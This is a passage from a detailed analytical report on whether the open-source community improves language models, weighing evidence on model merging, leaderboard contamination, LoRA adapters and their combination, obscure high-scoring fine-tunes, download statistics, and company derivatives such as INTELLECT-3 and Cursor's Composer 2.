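| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-trained | 94.4 | 91.6 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 81.1 | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 88.6 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 89.4 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 98.3 | 88.2 | 106.5 |

In seven of the eight rows, even the best merge scored lower than its specialists. The exception may not mean much, because a single weak specialist can raise the average above 100%. If a merge scores 95% as high as each of four specialists and 150% as high as a weak fifth, its average is (4 × 0.95 + 1.5)/5, or 106%.

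Still, a single model that keeps nine tenths of five different skills is useful. Here the more elaborate methods also earned their keep. The best overall was Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the weights that matter for each skill and copies only those changes into the base model. It averaged 89.7%, against 83.1% for plain averaging. (Several of the same researchers invented it, though the benchmark's code and specialists are public, so others can check.)

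He and colleagues conclude that merging works better on stronger base models. The evidence is good for instruction training, which improved merging in almost every comparison. As an explanation, they suggest that specialists with a longer shared history end up closer together. The evidence on size is more mixed. Larger pretrained models merged better, which He and colleagues say agrees with work by Yadav and others on Google models with up to 64 billion weights. But among the instruction-trained Llama models, the 8-billion version did worse than the 3-billion one with every method.

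The more important comparison is with a single model trained on all five subjects together. It usually did better in those subjects than the merges, and He and colleagues note that training several specialists costs about as much as training the joint model. But the merges, whose weights had stayed closer to the base model's, forgot less of what it knew in other areas, such as general knowledge and translation.

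### Why planned specialists merge better

He and colleagues considered using public fine-tunes and decided against it. Their reasons explain much of the difference between the two experiments:

- The quality of public models varies widely, and checking it takes a lot of manual work. A merge can't benefit from a parent that learned nothing useful.
- Good public specialists were easy to find in mathematics and coding but scarce in other subjects, such as multilingual work. Many public models were also trained on a bit of everything, so their skills overlap.
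- Two models can share an ancestor and still not fit together. CodeLlama and Llama 2 Chat both descend from Meta's Llama 2, but merging them badly damaged performance. Differences in how models split text into tokens, or in their architecture, can cause this.

The researchers avoided all three problems by training the specialist models themselves. Each parent model was good at one subject, the subjects barely overlapped, and all the parents started from the same weights.

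Part of the difference comes from the tests. MergeBench tests merged models on the tasks their parent models were trained for, while Hitit and colleagues used general benchmarks that most of the parents were never meant to improve on. A merge that takes a twelfth of the changes from each of twelve models has probably lost most of its skill at running a smart home, but nobody tested this.

Some evidence suggests that separate roles matter more than central planning. Hitit and colleagues also took three public fine-tunes for mathematics and three for medicine from each of the two Qwen models. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each subject as merging only the three relevant ones, and they infer that distinct specialisms interfere little. If so, members of a community could specialise without anyone directing them. But averaging keeps all these merges close to the base model, so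 they may have scored alike because none of them changed much. Settling this would require showing that the six-way merge kept a large improvement in both subjects.

### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Merges seemed to be doing extremely well in early 2024, so none of this would have been obvious then. The main evidence was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that Hugging Face had launched in 2023. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face built the ranking because its staff had found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. Developers gave no usable code and often chose the prompts that suited their own models. On the leaderboard, every model answered the same questions in the same order.

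It was a sensible solution to that problem, and Song and Zheng note in their survey that merges soon reached the top places. But a public ranking with fixed, published questions is a poor way to judge merges in particular.

One reason is that merges are so easy to make. Suppose someone makes 100 of them, all with a true score of 70, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 100 will show about 71.25 on average. That gain comes entirely from luck, yet it is larger than the one-point improvement that Hitit and colleagues measured. The owner then publishes that model, other people use it as a parent for new merges, and they again select the highest scorer.

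A more serious problem is contamination, where a model has trained on the questions used to test it. A contaminated fine-tune stores some of the answers in its weights, so its task vector contains them too, and a merge can inherit them. The person merging the models may not know this. Anyone who picks parents by their leaderboard scores will tend to pick contaminated ones, and after several rounds of merging it is hard to tell where the answers came in.

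Hugging Face eventually hid merges from the default view of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Users argued about this in a forum thread, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. One wrote that people needed to be more responsible about which models they merged and that the tests should be kept private. Others recalled that when Hugging Face added two new benchmarks, the order at the top changed drastically and many leading models never returned. A model that is really better should not usually lose its place at the top because of two more tests.

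In 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks on its leaderboard. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, who ran the leaderboard, said this was mainly because the old tests had become too easy, with models reaching ordinary human scores on several, and because some newer models showed signs of contamination. Some models moved by as many as 59 places under the harder version, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change. Instruction-trained models that Alibaba and Meta had released themselves took the first two places, with 43.02 and 36.67 points out of 100. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025.

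The high rankings of 2023 and early 2024 are weak evidence that merging made models more capable. A later drop in rank doesn't prove that a model's earlier score was inflated, since a harder test can also reorder models whose scores were valid. Controlled comparisons like the two above are much better evidence, and they find smaller effects.

### Merging inside large developers

Large companies merge models too, and He and colleagues give two examples. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models it had trained with different settings, which is the "soup" method from the previous section. For Command A, the Canadian company Cohere trained separate specialists and merged them, much as in MergeBench. According to Hitit and colleagues, the result was also similar, because the merged model kept much of the specialists' ability in their own subjects but did not surpass them. Hitit and colleagues also mention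 IBM's Granite embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for search), whose developers merged models with different training objectives to get a better teacher for distillation.

Researchers disagree about how common merging is. In 2025, He and colleagues wrote that developers still rarely used it in their main pipelines. In 2026, Song and Zheng called it a mainstream component of language-model development. Companies disclose only some of their methods, so both could be honest impressions.

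Averaging checkpoints from a single training run also helps. When the training steps are large, the weights keep jumping from one side of a basin to the other instead of settling at the bottom. For example, if the loss is w², four successive checkpoints at 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.3 have losses of 0.09, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.065. The average of the four weights is 0, where the loss is at its minimum of 0. Real checkpoints don't cancel out this exactly, but Hitit and colleagues cite several papers in which averaging along a training run improves the final model. Some developers now also average checkpoints during pre-training.

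This kind of merging requires the intermediate checkpoints, so if a developer releases only the finished weights, no one else can do it.

### Who gains more from merging?

Merging lets the community combine skills when somebody has found compatible parent models with different strengths, as Sakana did. When people merge the thousands of existing fine-tunes to make general progress, the gains level off at about one point, which is still worthwhile because merging takes so little compute.

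Merging is more useful inside a single company. One team can train a coding model with reinforcement learning (training by reward) while another works on safety, and the company can merge the results without having to combine the two methods in one training run. It also chooses the starting weights, divides the subjects between teams and knows what is in the training data, so it can keep test answers out. If the merged model performs poorly, the company can train one model on all the data instead, which MergeBench suggests is often the better choice.

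Community developers usually can't do that, because they don't have each other's data. They therefore need merging more than a company does, but they lack most of the conditions that make it work well. They could create some of these conditions by agreeing to use one base model, divide up the subjects and test every contribution on private questions. The maintainers in Raffel's imaginary CLAMP project do something close to this. The project would still be open, but people would no longer be improving models independently, and someone would have to act as maintainer.

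## What can a low-rank adapter add, and can adapters be combined?

Merging only recombines changes that somebody has already trained. Much of the community's own training produces low-rank adapters, the small add-ons that Sernau expected to add up to something like a full retraining. That would require that one adapter can hold a worthwhile improvement and that adapters from different people work together. The first condition mostly holds, but adapters that people trained without coordinating mostly don't work together.

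### How an adapter stores a change

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in W. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

y = Wx + s × B(Ax)

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 16. A turns the 4,096 input numbers into 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections to the output. The constant s scales these corrections. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

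W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. (Sernau's figure of several thousand times smaller requires a rank close to 1, or leaving most of the model's matrices without an adapter.)

A low-rank adapter needs fewer trained numbers because it restricts which changes are possible. For example, a 3×3 weight matrix might have a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 0, 2) and B = (0.5, 0, 1). The rows of BA are (0.5, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2), which are all multiples of A. This adapter has six trained numbers and changes four of the nine weights. No rank-1 adapter could raise the three weights on the diagonal and leave the others alone.

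After training, the owner can add sBA to W and get an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed. If owners keep their adapters separate instead, one server can hold a single base model and run many people's adapters on it at once.

### Training on a compressed model

Full fine-tuning needs memory for each weight, a gradient used to adjust it, and usually two running averages. In common number formats, this adds up to about 12 bytes per weight. Fine-tuning LLaMA's 65 billion weights would need 780 gigabytes, or about ten of the 80-gigabyte processors that large laboratories used in 2023.

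An adapter removes most of this, but the frozen weights still take 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, stores each weight in four bits, reducing the total to 32.5 gigabytes. It converts the weights back to a more precise format when it needs them for a calculation, and it keeps the adapter in that format throughout. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a typical training step is far too small to move a weight from one value to the next, but this doesn't matter for the frozen weights because they never change. QLoRA let Dettmers and colleagues fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte processor.

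Adapters save less computation than memory. For a matrix with N rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the changes to W. An adapter replaces the last N² with 6Nr multiplications involving A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

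### Do adapters match full fine-tuning?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. For continued pre-training, the team trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. For instruction training, they used sets of questions and answers totalling 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They tested code by the share of programs that worked on the first attempt, and maths on school word problems. The table gives the best score for each method, with adapters of rank 256.

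| Training | Adapter (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, continued pre-training | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction training | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, instruction training | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Rank 256 is much higher than most people use. In the code instruction training, rank 16 scored only 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes through the data.

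Adapters did preserve more of the model's other abilities. After continued pre-training on code, the rank-256 model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, against 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned one. In maths there was almost no difference.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, came to a more favourable conclusion. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate each time. On typical post-training datasets, high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning step for step. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

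The company gives two conditions for parity. First, every layer needs an adapter, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and many people copied them. But an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an adapter on the feed-forward layers with 240 million. Second, the adapter needs enough capacity for the data.

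The capacity condition explains much of the disagreement with Biderman and colleagues, who also adapted every layer. Thinking Machines Lab cites research finding that networks can store about two bits per weight, and estimates that memorising a text takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 2 7B has roughly 640 million weights, so it could store about 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens may contain 15 times that much, while the instruction datasets are well within the adapter's capacity.

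But this can't be the whole explanation. By the same estimate, a rank-64 adapter has room for about 320 million bits, over four times what the code instructions could need, and it still fell well short. The two-bit estimate may also be low, since *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 3.95 bits per weight for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found adapters very sensitive to the learning rate and other settings, so poor choices could explain some of the gap. The tests also differ. Thinking Machines Lab measured how well the model predicted text, and a small difference in prediction can come with a larger difference in how many programs run.

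More recent evidence suggests that adapters come very close to full fine-tuning but don't quite match it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the methods on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 examples from each of four customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as adapters in all 72 comparisons, but rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. Higher ranks added almost nothing. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an older comparison that repeated each run 10 to 20 times and found that adapters trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Some earlier claims that adapters matched full fine-tuning came from researchers who had picked their best checkpoint using the same data on which they reported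 results.

### Reinforcement learning needs very little room

Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the model attempts a problem and gets a reward if the answer is right. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but the reward conveys only about one bit of information. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights, or at least nine for each bit.

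This makes some kinds of reasoning training affordable for hobbyists. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project, TiNA, that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9. Larger runs still cost much more, because an adapter doesn't reduce the number of attempts the model has to make. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that an adapter could match R1-Zero's results, but hasn't tested this.

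A higher rank isn't always safer, either. In a common reinforcement-learning setup, Kazakov and Javat (2026, *Structure Over Scale*) found that adapters worked about equally well at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank rose.

A few hundred thousand bits can't contain much new mathematics. If that is enough to turn a mediocre solver into a good one, most of the ability was probably already in the base model. Yu and colleagues argue the same about fine-tuning in general. Adding a large body of new knowledge is closer to continued pre-training, where adapters do worst.

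### How common adapters are

In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. The site then hosted over 1.5 million models and was gaining more than 100,000 a month. Adapters made up about half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator, and a larger share with each later version. For newer models such as the image generator Flux and the language model Llama 3, people "overwhelmingly" use adapters. Audio developers rarely use them, and developers of image-recognition models almost always fine-tune all the weights.

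Text developers build on each other's work more than image developers do. Among 314,000 models, more than 96% of the vision models descended directly from an original base model, compared with 55% of the text models. Over 5% of the text models were at least five steps removed. Merging was also about 35 times more common for text. Some of this depth is only repackaging, because each compressed copy of a text model that people upload counts as a further step.

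These figures cover only the documented part of the site. Fewer than 30% of models name their parent and fewer than 15% report any accuracy score, so a useful adapter is hard to find even when one exists.

### Three ways to combine adapters

The simplest way to combine two adapters is to add them. The sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is itself an adapter, made by placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices. Two rank-16 adapters give one of rank up to 32, and 256 rank-16 adapters could in principle reach the full rank of 4,096, as Sernau's argument requires. Averaging the A and B matrices separately is a mistake, because multiplying the averages also produces B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained. Each product BA is a task vector, so adapters can interfere in the same ways as the fine-tunes discussed earlier.

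A second way to combine adapters is to learn how much of each one to use. LoraHub picks adapters at random from a library, gives each one a coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients until the combination does well on a few examples of the new task. AdaMerging can set a separate coefficient for each matrix. Neither method changes the adapters themselves.

Routing keeps the adapters separate and chooses among them while the model runs. Arrow, for example, compares each token's representation at every layer with the main direction of each adapter's weight change, then sends the token to the adapters that match best. It needs no examples of the new task, and it could use different adapters for a sentence about chemistry than for one about law.

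### Recycling 958 public adapters

Nearly all the early successes of these methods used adapters that researchers had trained themselves for the experiment. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on adapters that other people had uploaded. The team included Colin Raffel, who had proposed in a 2021 essay that models be built from shared patches.

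Researchers collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on 62 tasks, with 100 examples per task. Those examples could be used either to tune a mixture of public adapters or to train a new adapter from scratch. Many earlier papers had not compared the two.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model with no adapter | 46.7 |
| Arrow routing among 30 public adapters | 47.1 |
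| Plain average of 30 public adapters | 49.6 |
| LoraHub with 30 public adapters | 56.3 |
| The team's own tuned mixture of 30 public adapters | 65.2 |
| One new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7 |
| New adapter plus 30 public adapters, tuned | 67.5 |
| New adapter plus 30 adapters filled with random numbers, tuned | 67.2 |

A tuned mixture of public adapters does far better than the base model, but that comparison alone overstates the benefit of recycling, because one new adapter, used alone, does slightly better than the mixture. Adding public adapters to the new one gains 1.8 points, but adding adapters full of random numbers gains 1.5.

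The random adapters can't have transferred any knowledge. Liu and colleagues suspect that mixing them in keeps the new adapter from overfitting its 100 examples. But standard remedies for overfitting reached only 65.9%, so the explanation is still uncertain.

Several public adapters did improve the base model by more than 5% on some tasks when the team adjusted only their strength. Reuse also worked better when the team drew on the adapters it had trained for the other 61 tasks. As it removed the most closely related adapters, the benefit shrank until the remaining ones did no better than random numbers. Useful transfer seems to require a close match between tasks, which was rare among the 958 uncoordinated uploads.

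Sernau argues that many people can contribute because adapters cost little to train, but that low cost also lets anyone with a hundred examples train their own. A shared adapter is therefore valuable mainly when others can't easily reproduce it, for example because it was trained on private data or through a long reinforcement-learning run.

### Can two adapters solve what neither can alone?

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of facts in *Position*, which urges researchers to pause work on recycling adapters. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom, for example that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and another on where people live, for example that Frosk lives in Narik. They then asked the combined model where Zint's spouse lives.

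A model with two combined adapters could almost never answer a question that needed one fact from each. With real names and places but made-up relationships, six models with 3 to 70 billion weights scored between 1% and 8.8%, even when prompted to reason in steps. Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a much simplified, one-layer model. The first adapter, which stores that Zint's spouse is Frosk, changes the response to a question about Zint's spouse. The second changes the response to a question about Frosk's home. Asking where Zint's spouse lives partly triggers both, so their sum produces a blend of two answers. Nothing passes the name "Frosk" from one adapter to the other. A real model has many layers and can write out the intermediate name, so the proof doesn't establish that real models must fail, but the experiments are consistent with it.

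The researchers then added the same extra material to both adapters' training data. It gave both kinds of fact about invented people and places, along with step-by-step answers to questions that combined them. Accuracy on the real names rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%. Neither adapter had seen the other's real-name facts, so the pair was answering questions that neither could answer alone. Without the written-out steps, accuracy was at most 11.8%. When only one adapter received the extra material, it was at most 35.3%. When the worked examples covered different relationships, such as where people studied, accuracy was still 43.1% to 92.2%.

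So adapters can combine to do something new, provided their makers have trained them for it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Prabhakar and others improved performance on harder maths problems by joining adapters with separate skills. That method needed extra data from the target task to set the weights, and the harder problems mostly used larger numbers in a familiar format.

Combining adapters can also make a model worse. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on ordinary maths word problems and another on slightly longer ones, then tested the two together on even longer ones. A general model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 5% to 10%. A 7-billion-weight model already specialised in maths dropped from 68% to 34% with averaging and to 27% with routing. Its developer had trained it to solve problems partly by writing code, but the adapters' examples used only ordinary language,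 and the researchers think this suppressed a better method. People who fine-tune a model without knowing how it was trained can easily make it worse.

### Why an adapter fits only its own base model

An adapter records a change to particular weights, so it needs a model that has those weights. At a minimum, the sizes have to match, so an adapter made for a matrix with 4,096 columns can't be added to one with 5,120.

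To share an adapter, two models need corresponding internal units as well as matching sizes. Separately pretrained models lack this correspondence, which is also why they can't simply be averaged. In the three-column example above, A = (1, 0, 2) reads the first and third units. If those units respond to French words in one model and to closing brackets in another, an adapter trained to make a correction for French words in the first model will make it for closing brackets in the second.

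Fine-tunes of one base model are a partial exception because they inherit its units, which lets Horwitz and colleagues compare related models directly. An adapter made for one fine-tune may therefore still work on a closely related one, though this becomes less certain the more the two differ.

The community's stock of adapters is therefore much less impressive than its total size suggests, and every new base model starts with none. Hugging Face hosted hundreds of thousands of adapters when Liu and colleagues did their study. They chose the base model with the most public adapters at the time, but had only 958 left after removing files with no licence, unusual settings or broken weights. Their second experiment, on a newer Qwen model, had 1,956.

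## How good are the best community fine-tunes?

A typical public fine-tune is slightly worse than its base model, and a typical public adapter helps little with anyone else's task. But a few models could still be excellent. Models are easy to copy, so if one fine-tune in a thousand is outstanding and people can find it, everybody can use that one and ignore the rest.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, looked for such models among about 2,000 derivatives of four base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, the 7-billion-weight version, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each base model, they selected up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, taking the 300 most popular of each kind and 100 more at random. They put 2,500 questions to every model that would run, 500 each on school science, pronoun puzzles, general knowledge, short Python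 programs and grade-school maths.

A "hidden gem" is a model that scores in the top 1% of its family, is not in the top 1% by downloads, and outscores every model that is. All four families studied had some.

| Family | Best popular model, all questions (%) | Best hidden gem, all questions (%) | Gain (points) | Largest gain in maths (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6 | 73.2 | +1.6 | +5.5 |
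| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 | 79.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 74.7 | +3.4 | +12.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 69.6 | +14.0 | +40.1 |

Kahana and colleagues emphasise the rise in the Llama maths score from 83.2% to 96.0%. The model that reached 96.0% is obscure, but it is the chip company Nvidia's official maths fine-tune rather than a hobbyist's work. The best all-round Llama derivative is a different model, whose documentation reports only scores on South-East Asian languages.

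### Why Mistral gained the most

The best Mistral derivative scores 14 points higher than the best popular version, but still below the popular versions of Llama and Qwen, even though Qwen has less than half as many weights. So the community's work on Mistral was mostly catching up with what other developers had already achieved.

Mistral 7B came out in 2023, a year before the other three. The most likely explanation for its large gain is that its popular versions had received much less effective post-training, so outsiders did work that Alibaba and Meta had already done for their own models. The rankings fit this explanation, since the best popular version ranked about 62nd out of 280 in the Mistral family, compared with 41st out of 617 for Llama and 30th out of 650 for the larger Qwen.

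Part of the gain could also come from the format of the test. Kahana and colleagues cut answers off after 50 tokens on the multiple-choice questions and 512 on maths and code. A model that would have answered correctly loses marks if it is cut off first, so a fine-tune can gain some marks just by answering more briefly.

### Luck, practice problems and easy tests

The gain of 0.8 points for the larger Qwen model is 20 questions out of 2,500. If 30 of its derivatives were exactly as good as the popular version, and any two of these models disagreed on a tenth of the questions, the luckiest derivative would score about 0.9 points higher than the popular version. The measured gain could therefore easily be chance.

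Luck can't explain the Llama results. On the same assumptions, the luckiest of 617 equally good models would lead by about 1.4 points, well short of the observed 3.4. The 12.8-point gain in maths means 64 more correct answers out of 500.

A real gain can still be narrow. The maths test, GSM8K, comes with a public set of practice problems. Training on those is legitimate and should make a model better at similar problems, but it may not help much with anything else. In the Llama family, the largest gain in coding was 3.2 points. All five tests date from 2021 or earlier and their questions have been online ever since, so some fine-tunes may also have been trained on the test questions, by accident or deliberately.

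The obvious check is to test the winners on new questions. The paper's search experiment, described below, can't serve as that check because it defines the best model as the one that scored highest on the original 2,500 questions.

The tests are also easy by current standards. A model that gets 96% of grade-school word problems right can barely improve on them, and its score is weak evidence of whether it could solve harder ones. These results are good evidence that some obscure fine-tunes are better than the popular choice at particular tasks, but not that the community is extending what small models can do in general.

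### Finding one good model among thousands

Sticking with the official version is more sensible than it may look. A model picked at random from the Llama derivatives averaged 60.1%, compared with 71.3% for the best popular version. For the larger Qwen, the difference was 18 points. The random-pick averages overstate how well the typical upload performs, because three quarters of the selected models were the most popular ones. Of the 400 Mistral fine-tunes that the team chose, 160 failed to load or work, often because files were missing or current software no longer supported them.

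Documentation is little help in finding the best fine-tunes. Of the 24 winners (one for each family on each of the five tests and overall), 19 had no performance figures in their documentation and three had only irrelevant ones. A user could have found only the other two by searching the documentation. The winners were also scattered across their family trees, except that the best coding models in the larger Qwen family descended from Alibaba's own coding version.

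With so little information to guide them, people download models that are already popular. In the smaller Qwen family, the official versions account for over 80% of downloads. Kahana and colleagues also write that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face, which would be about 30 out of two million, receive 95% of all downloads. This is probably a mistake, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and together these accounted for only half of all downloads. The two teams count downloads differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

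Testing everything would solve the discovery problem at a high price, so Kahana and colleagues adapted a method called sequential halving, which quickly discards weak candidates and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. With an average budget of 50 questions per candidate, it works roughly like this:

1. Ask every model the same 30 questions and keep the best 100.
2. Ask the survivors 75 questions, again the same for all of them, and drop the weaker half.
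3. Repeat with 150, 300 and finally 600 questions, then take the best model.

The standard method drops only half of the candidates in the first round. Cutting straight to 100 candidates works better because most uploads are so much worse than the best ones that 30 questions are enough to reject them.

Testing every model on the same questions reduces the effect of luck. If two models that usually get 70% right answer separate sets of 30 questions, their scores will typically differ by about 12 percentage points. If they answer the same 30 questions and their answers differ on a tenth of them, the typical difference is about 6 points.

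Over 100 repetitions, the chosen model's average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. Dividing the same number of questions evenly among all candidates gave average ranks between 17 and 115.

This greatly reduces the amount of testing, since a full test takes 2,500 questions per model. But someone still has to download and run every candidate, and each new skill requires a new search. The 320 Llama fine-tunes alone take up about 5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. It would make sense for one organisation to run such searches and publish the winners, although developers can tune their models to the test questions if these are public, as happened with the Open LLM Leaderboard.

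### Who makes the models that people download?

Individuals and online volunteer groups appear to have overtaken companies in downloads. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, analyzed the site's own logs for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Among the most downloaded models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39% and that of online volunteer groups rose from zero to almost 10%.

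Much of this work is repackaging. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data. They convert models trained by others into formats that other programs can use, and often compress them. This lets many more people run the models, but it doesn't make the models more capable, and heavy compression usually makes them slightly worse.

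Credit can shift back to large developers depending on how one counts downloads. A download of a compressed Qwen model can count towards the person who compressed it or the company that trained it, and Longpre and colleagues use both methods in different parts of their analysis. Even without reassigning downloads to the original developer, DeepSeek and Qwen together receive 14% of recent downloads, and the market has started to concentrate again.

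Download shares are also a poor guide to who improves language models. Models that generate text made up only a fifth of downloads in 2025, and much of the growth in individual contributions came from people making artistic styles for Stable Diffusion. Merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Some downloads don't involve a user. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small, old Meta model whenever its developers test the software.

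### INTELLECT-3 and the cost of beating the original developer

The clearest improvements over official versions come from companies with a lot of computing power. Prime Intellect, which builds open tools for training models, started from GLM-4.5-Air, a pretrained base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, a model with 106 billion weights that uses 12 billion of them for each token.

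First they trained the base model on public datasets of questions and worked answers. The first round alone used about 217 billion tokens, including a lot of reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. Then they used reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths, programming and web research, where a program or another model could check the answers. The table compares the finished model with Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base and with Z.ai's next model, which is much larger.

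| Test | INTELLECT-3 (%) | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air (%) | Z.ai's GLM-4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 |

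This is a better comparison than most, because Z.ai's post-trained version is a serious competitor and the tests are harder than those in the hidden-gems study. Prime Intellect ran nearly all the tests itself, but it published the code for them, so others can check its results. The science gain of 1.1 points is too small to mean much. The gains of about 8 points each in programming and general knowledge are substantial.

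They also required a lot of computing power. Prime Intellect used 512 of Nvidia's H200 processors over two months, including trial runs. That is up to about 740,000 processor-hours. Meta used about a million to pre-train the largest LLaMA, but on much slower processors. Z.ai's own next model still scored higher on five of the six tests.

### Cursor's Composer models

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, specialized Kimi K2.5 for programming. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's research team continued pre-training it on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in a copy of Cursor's own product, where the model could edit files, run commands and search through a project.

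| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor (%) | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot (%) | Composer 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing bugs in public software projects, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points above its base model by Cursor's measurement, but only 0.7 above Moonshot's own figure for that model. The largest gain, 25 points, came on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its engineers' real work. Private questions are hard to train on by accident, but Composer 2 had practised with the same tools that the test uses, so some of the gain may come from that familiarity. That part of the gain will still help Cursor's customers, but it may not carry over to other programs.

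Composer 2 came close to the leading closed models of the time. On CursorBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%.

Its successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 and uses the same Kimi base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor reported that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual at a much lower price per task than its closed competitors. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* offers some outside support, reporting that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. These results make it one of the strongest known derivatives of an open-weight model, at least in programming.

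### Did sharing or new compute produce the gains?

The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, as saying that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much compute for further training as Moonshot used to train the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, or nearly six times the base model's. These are the company's estimates, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the Composer 2 figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", not of the total compute.

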